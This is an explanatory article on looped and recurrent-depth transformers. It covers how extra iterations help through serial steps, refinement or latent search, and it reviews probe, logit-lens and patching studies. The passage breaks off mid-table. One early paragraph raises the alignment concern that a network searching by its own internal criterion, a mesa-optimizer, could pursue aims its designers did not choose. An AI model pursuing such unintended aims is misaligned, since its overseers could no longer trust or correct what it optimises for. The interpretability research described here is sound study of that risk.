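# Looped and recursive reasoning models: what extra iterations compute, and whether they search

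## Looping a network and how to tell search from other computation

A looped transformer is a neural network that runs the same layers several times before it gives an answer. An ordinary transformer, the kind behind most language models, runs each layer once. Researchers also call the looped design "recurrent-depth", and since 2025 they have built it at two scales. Huginn and Ouro are language models with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) have only millions of parameters and work on Sudoku, mazes and puzzles made of small coloured grids.

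Several of these models get more answers right when they run for more iterations, or passes through the shared layers, but the reason is less clear. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced Huginn in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, hoping that reasoning in vectors would permit "the deep exploration of multiple directions simultaneously", which would be a kind of search. But a network can also improve with more iterations by carrying out a fixed sequence of steps or settling towards a single answer, and its score would look the same.

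Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, ask whether a trained network searches because one that searches using its own criterion could pursue aims its designers did not choose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, but leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the danger.

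### What the loop repeats

A transformer turns each piece of its input, such as a word fragment or a cell of a puzzle, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer turns these vectors into new ones of the same length. Its attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The layer's parameters are fixed after training, while the vectors change with every input and at every layer. In a looped model, the vectors passed from one iteration to the next make up the latent state, which is not text and can't be read without special tools.

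The vectors have the same length when they leave the last layer as when they enter the first, so they can be passed through the layers again. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a language model with 22 layers that runs its whole stack twice. The 23rd layer application uses the weights of layer 1, the 24th those of layer 2, and so on up to the 44th. The model saves memory by storing only 22 layers, but it does about as much arithmetic as a model with 44. Other reasoning models get extra computation by writing out intermediate steps, and each word fragment they write requires another run of the network. A looped model does its extra computation before it writes the next fragment, so looping adds no text.

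Most of the designs fit one update rule:

s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})

Here s_i is the latent state after iteration i, R is the shared block of layers, and e is the encoded problem. In Huginn, two separate layers produce e from the prompt. The initial state s_0 is random noise, the four-layer shared block updates the state at each iteration, and two more layers turn the last state into a prediction. With 32 iterations, the eight stored layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

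The e inside the brackets stands for input injection, which gives the loop the problem again at every iteration. Geiping and colleagues justify it by comparison with gradient descent, which improves a solution through small repeated corrections and needs the data for each one. Some models don't use input injection. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) calls designs such as Ouro's "carry loops", because the prompt enters once and afterwards only the state carries it.

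### Where repeated iteration leads

The square root of 2 makes a loop small enough to follow by hand. Take a guess, divide 2 by it, and average the two numbers:

s_i = (s_{i-1} + 2/s_{i-1}) / 2

Starting from 1, the rule gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. If the guess is too high, 2 divided by the guess is too low, and the average of the two is closer to the root than the guess was. The 2 corresponds to e. It enters at every step, and the same rule would find the square root of 3 if the 2 were replaced with a 3.

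At the square root of 2 the two numbers are equal, so another iteration changes nothing. Such a state is called a fixed point. The square root of 2 is also an attractor, meaning a state (or a small set of states) that nearby states approach under repeated iteration. Here every positive starting guess approaches it. A fixed point need not be an attractor. Zero is a fixed point of the rule "double the number", but repeated doubling moves any other starting number further from zero.

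Whether a network's loop settles depends partly on how the network is built. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran untrained 12-layer models with and without input injection. None were stable without injection, but most were stable with it, except those that used Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps. A loop on a single number, s_i = a·s_{i-1} + b·e, where e represents the problem, illustrates the difference. If a is 0.5, the gap between two different starting states halves at each iteration, and both end at 2b·e, which depends only on the problem. If a is 1, as in a loop without injection when the network's nonlinear parts are left out, the gap never closes.

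Geiping and colleagues use the term path independence for loops that end in the same state wherever they start. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Ma, 2026) uses a related property to reduce the compute that looped models need. The closer the states come to fixed points, the less the route to them matters. However, reaching a fixed point is little evidence of whether a loop searches, because a program that finds the solution to a Sudoku by trial and error and then stops changing it has also reached a fixed point.

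### Four ways to gain from iterations

Some problems require serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave their models a shuffled list of links between nodes and asked which node lies a given number of links from a starting node. Each node points to exactly one other, so the model never has to choose which link to follow. A model with too few layer applications runs out of steps before the chain ends, and extra iterations help by providing more steps.

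Iterative refinement repeatedly corrects a single working answer. The averaging rule improves its answer at every step, but it doesn't search, because it never holds a second candidate or rejects one. If the loop stops early, refinement still gives an approximate answer, whereas a serial computation such as the walk along the links gives only an earlier node, which may be correct as an intermediate result but is useless as an answer. Looped language models look more like iterative refinement in at least one respect. Zhang (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, treats the states after successive iterations as predictions of the same next word fragment that get stronger as the loop proceeds.

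Internal search is computation within a single run that holds or generates several alternatives and uses a test to select among them. Suppose a Sudoku cell can take only a 3 or a 7, and no other cell has a forced value. A backtracking solver writes the 3, fills in whatever follows from it, and some moves later finds a row with no place left for a 9. This contradiction is the test that rules out the 3, so the solver erases the 3 and everything derived from it, then writes the 7. Reasoning models that work in text do this visibly. In an example from Raschka, a model looking for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21 writes down 5 and 5, finds that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Whether looped models do something similar in their latent state is an open question.

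Search can happen without backtracking. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained a small recurrent model to report which of two nodes in a network of links can be reached from a given start. They found evidence that the model's states track a frontier spreading outwards from the start, and that the model then compares the two candidates with what the frontier has reached. This counts as search under the definition above, although the model never withdraws a guess. A solver may also finish a hard-looking puzzle without searching. For example, a Sudoku program that fills in only forced cells will finish many easy grids by serial computation alone.

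The remaining possibility is that the benefit arises in training and is already present after one iteration. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) decoded a released TRM's answer after each step of its recursion, on 400 grid puzzles where the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The model solved 38.25% of them after the first step and 40.50% after the last, so further iteration at test time added only 2.25 percentage points. They suggest that recursion may still have helped the network learn a good first answer during training. Deep supervision, which scores the answer at several points along the run during training, probably contributes. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports that it appears to be a main driver of performance in another recursive puzzle solver.

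This possibility makes some common comparisons hard to interpret. When a looped model beats an unlooped one, the loop may have helped during training, at test time, or both. Running one trained model for different numbers of iterations isolates the test-time benefit, provided the model can give a sensible answer when it stops early. More than one explanation can also apply to the same system. TRM's last two percentage points could come from refinement while the first 38 come from training, and a backtracking solver does plenty of serial computation between guesses.

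### Tests that can separate them

Outward behaviour cannot show whether a network is searching. Hubinger and colleagues argued that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm inside it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without running any procedure to do so. For a looped model, this raises four more practical questions. Can we read intermediate results from the latent state? Does changing those results change the answer? Does the method still work beyond the length the model trained on? Does the state represent alternatives, some of which the model then rejects?

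Researchers usually read a network's internal state with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a given fact from that state. Sesodia and colleagues trained one for every layer and every node along the walk, and tested it on prompts it had not seen. A probe can score well for the wrong reasons, so they also trained control probes on shuffled labels and subtracted the controls' accuracy. Even high accuracy after this correction shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

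The logit lens decodes an intermediate state with the model's own output layer, as if the run had ended there, and returns the model's probabilities for each possible answer. It needs no extra training, and it suits looped models because every iteration ends at the same layer as the final one. However, it can miss information that is still present in the state. In one of the link-following models, the lens gave almost no probability to nodes that the walk had already passed, while probes could still recover them about two iterations later. The output layer also always spreads its probability over several candidates, even in a network that only refines, so a second-ranked answer in the lens is not necessarily an alternative under consideration.

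Activation patching intervenes in a run by overwriting some of its activations with ones stored from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. One run completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris, and another completes "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference; if nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. In a looped model, the experimenter can copy the latent state from one run into another after some iteration and let the remaining iterations finish.

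Input injection makes the negative result harder to interpret. Running the averaging rule for 3 gives a state of 1.75 after two iterations. Copying that state into the run for 2 gives 1.4464 and then 1.4146, which approaches the square root of 2. The loop used the copied state, but the injected 2 corrected the error it introduced. With an attractor of this kind, an experimenter has to check the iterations just after the patch as well as the final answer.

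A looped model can be tested beyond its trained length with longer problems or with more iterations on the same problem. A model that has learned a reusable step should handle both, while one that has fitted a routine to its training depth probably will not. Many looped models get worse if they run for too long, which researchers call overthinking. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that a model can run indefinitely without this decay only if its fixed points attract nearby states, depend on the input, and persist under small changes to the parameters. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, observed later iterations overwriting correct deductions and undoing finished solutions. With an added connection that retains useful earlier states, a model with seven million parameters kept improving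 on hard Sudoku puzzles past 20,000 effective steps. This is strong evidence that the model learned a reusable procedure, but the averaging rule would also pass this kind of test at any length.

Only the question about alternatives bears on search specifically, and it is the hardest to answer. Finding several candidates in the latent state does not establish search. Cheng and Zhang note that earlier theoretical work showed that latent vectors can hold several search frontiers at once, but that later experiments found similar patterns in models with no recurrence, and that the patterns did not always affect the answer. Seeing a candidate disappear does not establish search either, because refinement also replaces wrong digits with right ones. For a Sudoku model, a convincing experiment would locate the tentative 3 in the latent state and the contradiction that follows from it, then patch out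 the contradiction to see whether the 3 stays.

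## Looped transformers on tasks whose intermediate steps are known

To work out what each iteration contributes, researchers need tasks with known correct intermediate results. A running total qualifies because it has exactly one correct value after each number, whereas a half-solved Sudoku can be in many acceptable states. Much of the best evidence about what happens inside a loop therefore comes from small networks that compute running totals or follow chains of links.

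### Iterating longer on harder problems

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the transformer's stack of different layers with one shared block that updates every position of the input at each iteration. It also added a halting mechanism that estimates after each iteration whether a position is finished. Finished positions keep their state while the others continue. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories, a model with halting had an average error of 0.29%, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary transformer. Positions ran for an average of 2.3 iterations when the answer depended on one sentence of the story, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. The model seemed to use more iterations when the answer took more steps, although the stories in the three-sentence tasks were also much longer.

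Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tested whether a network trained only on easy problems could solve harder ones by iterating longer. Their "deep thinking" networks loop a block of convolutional layers, which combine each cell of the input with its neighbours, instead of a transformer block. One task was the prefix sum. The network reads a string of bits and must report, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0), so 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. After training on 32-bit strings, the looped networks got more than 90% of longer strings right with enough extra iterations, while unlooped networks of 40 to 48 layers got less than 25% of 40-bit strings right. When the researchers decoded a network's answer after every iteration, the early bits settled first and the last bits only at the end, as they would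 for a person working along the string.

The networks also learned to draw the shortest path through a maze. After training on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations, they solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes, and five more iterations raised this above 70%. This result doesn't show that the networks searched, because mazes like these can normally be solved without trying out different directions. The kind of program that generated them normally leaves only one route between any two points, which can be found by blocking off dead ends, cell by cell, until only that route remains.

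On much larger problems, the networks showed the overthinking described earlier, in which further iterations spoil an answer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, suspected two causes. The state may lose details of the problem as errors build up, so they used input injection, which they call recall. The network may also learn behavior tied to specific iterations, such as the fifth, that doesn't help at the five-hundredth. To discourage this, they ran the network for a random number of iterations, treated the resulting state as a new starting point, and trained the network to reach the solution from there within another random number of iterations.

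With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 59×59 mazes and many 201×201 mazes, and networks trained on 32-bit strings handled 512-bit strings. They settled at a fixed point instead of degrading over thousands of iterations. *DART* (2026) continues the research on this jump from easy to hard problems, keeping the recurrent architecture and changing only the training.

### What a loop can compute in principle

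A looped transformer has fewer parameters than an unlooped one of the same effective depth, which could make it much weaker. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested this by comparing a block of L layers run T times with a stack of L × T separate layers. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, one layer got 0.0% right when run once and 99.6% when run 12 times, while 12 separate layers got 100%. On symbolic arithmetic problems, one layer scored 24.5% with one iteration and 73.2% with eight, the same as eight separate layers. They trained a new model for each number of iterations, so these gains combine the effects of looping during training and at test time.

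They found a similar pattern in language models on reasoning, but not on factual recall. Four layers run six times scored 56.9% on simple reasoning tests, such as tracing which value a variable ends up with, against 47.5% for 24 separate layers. On factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, the looped model scored 6.7%, against 11.2% for the 24-layer model. Looping made up for the missing depth, but it didn't replace the parameters in which a model stores facts.

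Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped transformer can reproduce written reasoning. If an ordinary transformer writes m intermediate word fragments for inputs of a fixed length, some looped transformer produces the same output after m iterations, using slightly more layers in its block and somewhat longer vectors. The looped model starts with m blank positions after the prompt, and a counter in its latent state lets it fill one more at each iteration. Attention brings in the result from the previous position, and the feed-forward network converts it into the vector for the next fragment. Since a language model can write out a backtracking search, a looped model can in principle carry one out in its latent state. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

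Some problems need far fewer iterations than steps. Graph connectivity asks whether a path leads from one node of a network to another. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a looped transformer can solve it for n nodes with about log₂ n iterations. Let B_l(i, j) be true if a path of at most 2^l links leads from node i to node j. The loop then applies one rule:

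B_{l+1}(i, j) is true if, for some node k, both B_l(i, k) and B_l(k, j) are true.

A long path exists if two paths of half the length meet at some midpoint k. Each iteration doubles the length covered, so four iterations are enough for 16 nodes and ten for 1,024. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve the problem for networks of every size. The construction saves depth by adding n³ blank positions, in which it checks all the midpoints at once. For 1,024 nodes, that is about a billion positions.

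This construction comes close to a search, since it tests every possible midpoint and keeps the pairs of nodes that one connects. But Merrill and Sabharwal specified the computation themselves, and their training experiments used unlooped transformers on a different task. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites evidence that transformers have more trouble learning connectivity as the graphs grow. Researchers have to train a looped transformer and examine its internal computation to find out which method it learns.

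### Following links round a shuffled cycle

The link-following task of Sesodia and colleagues uses a single cycle of 16 nodes, and each question is about a walk of 1 to 15 links, or hops. Suppose the shuffled list includes 6→2, 3→11, 2→9 and 11→6, and the question is which node is four hops from 3. The link from 3 leads to 11. The link from 11, elsewhere in the list, leads to 6. The link from 6 leads to 2, and the link from 2 leads to 9, which is the answer.

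Doubling would take fewer rounds than walking one hop at a time. The first round would join 3→11 and 11→6 into 3→6, and 6→2 and 2→9 into 6→9. The second would join those two links into 3→9, so four hops take two rounds and eight take three. A model that used doubling would jump from 6 to 9, while a model that walked would pass through every node in order.

The main looped model ran a block of four layers eight times and had 3.22 million parameters. Sesodia and colleagues compared it with a stack of 32 separate layers, which has the same effective depth but 25.72 million parameters. They trained each model from several random starting points without giving it the intermediate nodes. They counted a run as successful if it reached 80% accuracy at every number of hops from 1 to 15. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

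| Task and training | Four layers run eight times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs succeed | 0 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 16 nodes, learning rate 0.001, with the answer also scored at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not applicable | 2 of 5 |
| 32 nodes, learning rate 0.0003 | solves up to 6, 0 and 1 hops in three runs | up to 1 hop in each of three runs |

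The unlooped network can represent a solution, since it learned one in four of five runs at the middle rate. The comparison shows that the looped network learns the task under a wider range of training settings. But weight sharing wasn't the only difference, because the looped network also had different initial weights and a learned signal that marked the current iteration for the block. The signal doesn't seem essential, since three of four looped runs succeeded without it.

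The 16-node cycle also allows a shortcut. Fifteen hops forward lead to the same place as one hop back, so no question needs more than eight steps. With 32 nodes, going backward is never shorter than going forward, and both networks did much worse. One looped run learned the first six hops, but the other two did no better than the unlooped networks, so the evidence that looping helps on longer chains comes from a single run.

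Effective depth still mattered, as no model with an effective depth of eight or less succeeded at the highest learning rate. At an effective depth of 32, blocks of two, four and eight layers succeeded in at least four of five runs, but a 16-layer block applied twice never succeeded. The number of repetitions therefore mattered even when the total number of layer applications was the same.

### The staircase

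Sesodia and colleagues then trained probes to find when each node of the walk became readable, which they defined as the point where a probe beat its control by 50 percentage points. In one run of the looped model on four-hop questions, the first node became readable at layer application 8, the second at 11, the third at 15 and the answer at 16. This order is what a step-by-step walk would produce, whereas doubling would not require computing the third node.

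The unlooped 32-layer network showed a different pattern when it solved the task at the lower learning rate. In one run, none of the four nodes was readable before layer 26, and all four were readable by layer 30. Scoring the answer at intermediate layers during training gave this network a staircase too, though with uneven steps. So weight sharing encourages a staircase to form without any training signal at intermediate layers, but it isn't required.

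The number of hops the model advanced per iteration depended on how many iterations it had during training. On eight-hop questions, a two-layer block with 16 iterations advanced about one hop per iteration in two of three runs, and had finished by iteration 12. A four-layer block with eight iterations also advanced roughly one hop per iteration, but took two iterations for the first hop and caught up later. An eight-layer block with four iterations covered several hops in each. The two-layer block also worked forward on 12-hop questions, even though working backward would have taken only four steps. Probes found all twelve forward nodes but did poorly on the backward ones.

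The third run of the two-layer block was an exception. The answer to eight-hop questions was readable by iteration 10, but the second to seventh nodes were never readable, even though that run answered 99% of the questions correctly. The model may have used a different method or stored the nodes in a form that these probes could not read.

Sesodia and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the models used the information the probes found. They took two prompts with the same cycle but different starting nodes, and copied the latent state near the answer from one prompt to the other. On six-hop questions, in two of three runs, patching after the second iteration always made the model give the answer to the prompt the state came from. In the third run, this required patching after the sixth iteration, when the model may already have finished the walk.

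The test was much less successful in a harder version, where the two prompts had different cycles but the same starting node. If the state encodes only that the current node is 6, the receiving run should continue from 6 along its own links. Only one of five runs did this more often than chance, and at most 19% of the time. One possible reason is that the state records where in the list the next link is written, and that place holds a different link in the other prompt. The patching shows that the copied state controls the answer, but not how each iteration finds the next node.

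*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer causal evidence from a related task. Its models read a list of rearrangements, such as "swap the first two of four cards", and must give the combined result after each one. This resembles the prefix sum, with rearrangements in place of bits. Doubling would also work here, and earlier studies found that ordinary transformers learn parallel methods on such tasks. The looped models instead worked through the list in order, solving a fixed number of items per iteration.

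Training determined that number. Models trained with one iteration per item advanced 1.00 items per iteration. Those trained with half as many iterations advanced 2.00, and those with a quarter as many advanced 4.00. Across 23 models, the pace almost exactly matched the slowest that would finish the list in time. To test cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues altered the state at one item partway through a run and let the run finish. Later items that the model had not yet reached came out wrong, while those it had already solved were unaffected. The boundary between affected and unaffected items moved along the list at the measured pace, as it should if each result depends on the one before.

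These models also show why extra iterations help at first and then hurt. One group of models was trained on lists of 32 items with about eight iterations, too few to finish the last items. Accuracy was 69% at eight iterations, rose to 97% at 16, and fell to 78% at 48. Since the model's pace is known, one can calculate when it will reach the end of the list and stop it there, which avoids most of the overthinking. Models trained with more iterations stayed stable for longer.

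Looking only at the last iterations would have missed all this, because once a model has finished and reached a fixed point, successive iterations look alike and skipping one makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping one iteration preserved every correct answer in all 50 models they could test, although the models differed greatly in how well they handled longer inputs. Studies of language models that settle towards fixed points have the same problem, since the useful computation may be over before the measurements begin.

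Four looped transformers trained on 32-bit strings from the prefix-sum task of Schwarzschild and colleagues. Two of the four got every bit right on at least 96% of 128-bit strings, but none solved any 256-bit strings. The convolutional networks of Bansal and colleagues can solve 512-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention lets distant parts of the input interfere with the learned procedure, whereas convolution protects it from them.

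### One operation or several

Iterations that share weights can still compute different things, because the block receives a different state each time. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) took models that follow links and decoded their answers after each iteration. In a single model, some walks advanced mainly one node per iteration and others mainly two. A model that had to fit eight hops into six iterations moved at an irregular pace. In the examples they show, the walks stayed at the answer after reaching it, while the loop kept running.

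One experiment tested whether the state selects the operation by freezing a trained block and inserting a small linear map before one additional iteration. The map adjusts the state at each position separately, so it can't move information between positions or look up a link by itself. One map made the block advance one node beyond its answer in 99.6% of cases, and another made the same block advance two nodes in 98.2%. The maps became less reliable with repeated use, and by the eighth additional iteration a mixture of the two gave the correct node only about 10% of the time.

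The two operations differed largely in their attention patterns, which determine where each position reads from. Copying the pattern from a two-hop run into a one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap also worked. Wu and colleagues chose these models because they already showed both speeds, so the figures don't measure how common such flexibility is. They found a similar effect in Ouro after lightly fine-tuning it to track a letter as it passes from person to person. With attention patterns from a steered run, Ouro answered 248 of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly, compared with none before.

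The operations the maps could select depended on how the block was trained. When it was trained to produce the next node at every iteration, a map could later make it take one hop in 100% of cases but two hops in only 13.2%. When it was trained only on the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. This suggests that the maps mostly select operations the block has already learned. Choosing between one hop and two isn't internal search, because both follow the same path and the model has no alternative answers to compare.

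Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, approach the differences between iterations from the training data. An existing method called TracIn estimates how much a training example helped or hurt on a test example by comparing the parameter changes that would reduce the error on each. In a looped model, the change to the shared weights is a sum with one term for each iteration. The influence score therefore splits in the same way:

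total influence = I_1 + I_2 + … + I_T

Here I_t is the training example's influence on iteration t of the test run, and T is the number of iterations. An example that helps early iterations and harms late ones can have a total influence near zero and so look irrelevant. On Sudoku, Kaissis and colleagues linked the benefit of extra iterations at test time to influence late in the loop. The method can show which iterations a training example affected, but not what operation those iterations perform.

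The ordered intermediate results and the effects of altering them are strong evidence that looped transformers can learn a serial algorithm. But they do not show that the models search, because each node in the cycle has one successor and each list of rearrangements has one correct running result. A test for search needs nodes with several outgoing links, like those in the branching networks Cheng and Zhang used to train their recurrent model.

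## A latent recurrent model that learned to search a graph

Cheng and Zhang built their task, ProsQA-Ext, from statements of the form "A is B", each representing a one-way link from A to B. A node can have several outgoing links, and no path returns to its starting point. Each question names a starting node, called the root, and two candidates, only one of which can be reached from the root. The models trained on 400,000 problems whose answers were three to six hops from the root and were tested on problems whose answers were seven to twelve hops away.

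A small graph shows what the task requires. Suppose the shuffled statements give the links R→A, R→B, A→C, B→C, B→D and D→E, along with a separate chain S→T, T→U, U→V. The root is R and the candidates are E and V. A solver that follows one path at a time might go from R to A and on to C, find no way out, and have to return to R. A breadth-first search follows all the links at once. It keeps a frontier F_d, the set of nodes that a path of exactly d links reaches from the root:

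F_0 = {R}, F_1 = {A, B}, F_2 = {C, D}, F_3 = {E}

E turns up at the third step and V never does, so the answer is E.

### Five variants of one model

Cheng and Zhang trained five variants of the same four-layer transformer from random initial weights. The direct variant answers immediately. The written-steps variant, trained on worked examples, writes out the shortest path before answering. The pause-token variant gets six copies of a learned blank token before it answers, which give it more positions to compute in but no new information.

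The other two are latent variants. They take the output vector at the last position and feed it back in as the next input, without turning it into a word:

z_1 = N(h_n), z_{t+1} = N(h_{n+t})

Here n is the length of the prompt, h_n is the last layer's output at position n, and N is a normalisation step. Each model produces six such vectors, and its training data contain no intermediate steps. The method comes from Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Unlike these models, Coconut is trained on written steps, which are gradually replaced with latent vectors.

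This recurrence differs from a looped transformer's. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, call it width-based, because each pass adds a position that later positions can attend to. A looped transformer instead reapplies its block to the positions it already has. In the latent variants, the sixth vector comes after 24 successive layer applications, but the prompt goes through the four layers only once. Cheng and Zhang didn't train a looped transformer, so it is an open question whether one would learn the same method.

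The full-latent variant can still attend to the prompt when it answers, but the bottleneck-latent variant has only the six vectors, so they must contain all the information that determines its answer.

On problems of three to six hops, both latent variants were almost perfect, and the pause-token variant was nearly as good. The written-steps variant also did well, but did worse as the paths got longer. The direct variant did worst. On problems of seven to twelve hops, the bottleneck-latent variant did slightly better than the full-latent variant, and both clearly beat the pause-token and direct variants. The written-steps variant did worst, although it was the only one that was shown how to solve the problems.

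### Counting links instead of following them

The training graphs inherit a flaw from ProsQA, the dataset that Hao and colleagues made for Coconut. The correct candidate tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one, so a model can often guess the answer without following any path. The root's neighbours give a similar clue, because the one on the correct path tends to have fewer incoming and more outgoing links than the others.

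To find out which variants used these clues, Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs with the same correct path. They redirected one or two irrelevant links to the correct candidate in one graph and to the wrong candidate in the other. This strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token variants, but had much less effect on the latent variants and almost none on the written-steps variant. In a second set of pairs, they changed the links around the root's neighbours. The written-steps variant then often took a wrong first step and gave a wrong answer, while the other variants hardly changed. It had learned to write proofs by training on correct ones, but it still chose the first step partly by counting links.

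The longer test problems also lack one of these clues. Their generator builds two chains of equal length, puts a candidate at the end of each, and adds no further links into either end, so both candidates have exactly one incoming link. The direct and pause-token variants may do badly on these graphs because of the longer paths, the missing clue or both. The latent variants still did best without this clue, which is good evidence that they had learned to use the paths.

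### Signs of an expanding frontier

Cheng and Zhang next compared the models' vectors with the frontiers of a breadth-first search. If a vector encodes the frontier, problems with similar frontiers should produce similar vectors. For each pair of problems, Cheng and Zhang measured the distance between the vectors and the distance between the frontiers, then correlated the two sets of distances. In the latent variants, later vectors matched deeper frontiers, most consistently in the bottleneck-latent variant. The direct and pause-token variants showed almost no such progression. The pattern resembles the staircase in looped transformers that follow a single chain, but here each stage corresponds to a set of nodes.

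A simpler method, walking backwards from a candidate to its root, might also solve the long test graphs. Their side branches appear never to rejoin the main chains, so the walk would be serial computation with no choice between links. Cheng and Zhang compared the vectors with the nodes such a walk would visit and found no consistent progression.

Their causal test used activation patching on pairs of graphs that differ by one exchange of links. In the small graph, suppose B→D and T→U become B→U and T→D. Every node keeps the same number of links, but R now leads to V instead of E. After one step, the frontier is {A, B} in both graphs, so copying the altered run's state into the original run should change nothing. After two steps, the frontier is {C, D} in the original graph and {C, U} in the altered one. Copying the state at this point should change the answer to V, because the original graph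 also has the link U→V. If the exchange is one link further along, the copied state should start to change the answer one step later.

In the bottleneck-latent variant, the deeper the exchange, the later the copied vector began to change the answer. On eight-hop problems with the exchange at depth four, copying raised the share of redirected answers by up to 69.9 percentage points. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent variant and absent in the pause-token variant.

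The model can cover twelve hops with six vectors, so it doesn't advance exactly one hop per step. Cheng and Zhang call the procedure a "soft" loop. The bottleneck-latent variant kept its accuracy with five or seven vectors instead of six, but the full-latent variant was sensitive to removing one vector and the pause-token variant to adding one.

### The circuit inside the bottleneck model

The model's recurrent updates can use 20 components: 16 attention heads and four feed-forward networks. Cheng and Zhang removed components one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average over many problems, until any further removal would have changed too many answers or distorted the model's preference between the candidates too much. This left a circuit of eight components. On new problems of seven to twelve hops, the circuit chose the same candidate as the full model 90.9% of the time. Keeping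 only the other 12 components gave 52.7% agreement, and keeping eight random components gave 55.8%, both close to the 50% expected by chance. The circuit covers only the recurrent updates, because the experiment left the encoding of the prompt and the final readout intact.

One head in the last layer looks up links. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, then reads the values where the two match. Swapping the left-hand nodes of two statements affected the answer mainly through the keys, and swapping the right-hand nodes did so mainly through the values. In the small graph, a state containing B would match the key for "B is D" and retrieve D. The layer's feed-forward network then helps combine the retrieved nodes with the existing state for the next step.

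Three heads in the same layer also compare the state with the candidates. When Cheng and Zhang gave these heads a query from a run that started at the other chain's root, the model's preference for the correct candidate weakened. It also weakened when they took the candidates' keys from a graph with the two end nodes swapped. Making both changes together restored the preference, as expected if the heads test for a match. The candidates' keys already contain some information about the surrounding graph, so a match may be possible before the frontier reaches the candidate. This could partly explain how six steps cover twelve hops.

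### Whether one vector holds several branches

For this to be a breadth-first search, a single vector has to represent several nodes at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that it can. In their construction, the vector after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c)

where V_c is the set of nodes within c hops of the root, |V_c| is their number, and u_v is the vector for node v. The node vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. In the small graph, V_3 contains R, A, B, C, D and E, so t_3 is the sum of six node vectors divided by √6. Its overlap with the vector for E is 1/√6, or about 0.41, and its overlap with the vector for V is zero. The model answers by comparing the two overlaps. With this method, a two-layer transformer needs only as many steps as the longest distance in the graph. The best known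 result for written steps needs a number that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on problems of three to four hops. It solved almost all of them, while two-layer models that wrote out their steps or answered directly solved about 75%. The Coconut model's latent vectors overlapped more with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones, and most with nodes on the frontier. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the model's answer depended on this pattern.

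Several groups did so in 2026, and the answer depended heavily on how the model was trained. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small pretrained language model, with the Coconut method. They also trained a control on the same schedule, with fixed learned tokens in place of the recurrent vectors. Hao and colleagues had seen the model's probability move from several nodes towards those on the way to the target as it took more latent steps, and had interpreted this as a sign of breadth-first search. The control showed the same pattern without any recurrence.

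*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch. The table shows accuracy on versions of ProsQA with the latent vectors (or, in the control, the fixed tokens) kept or removed.

| Model | Source | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, Coconut | Aswal and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.8% |
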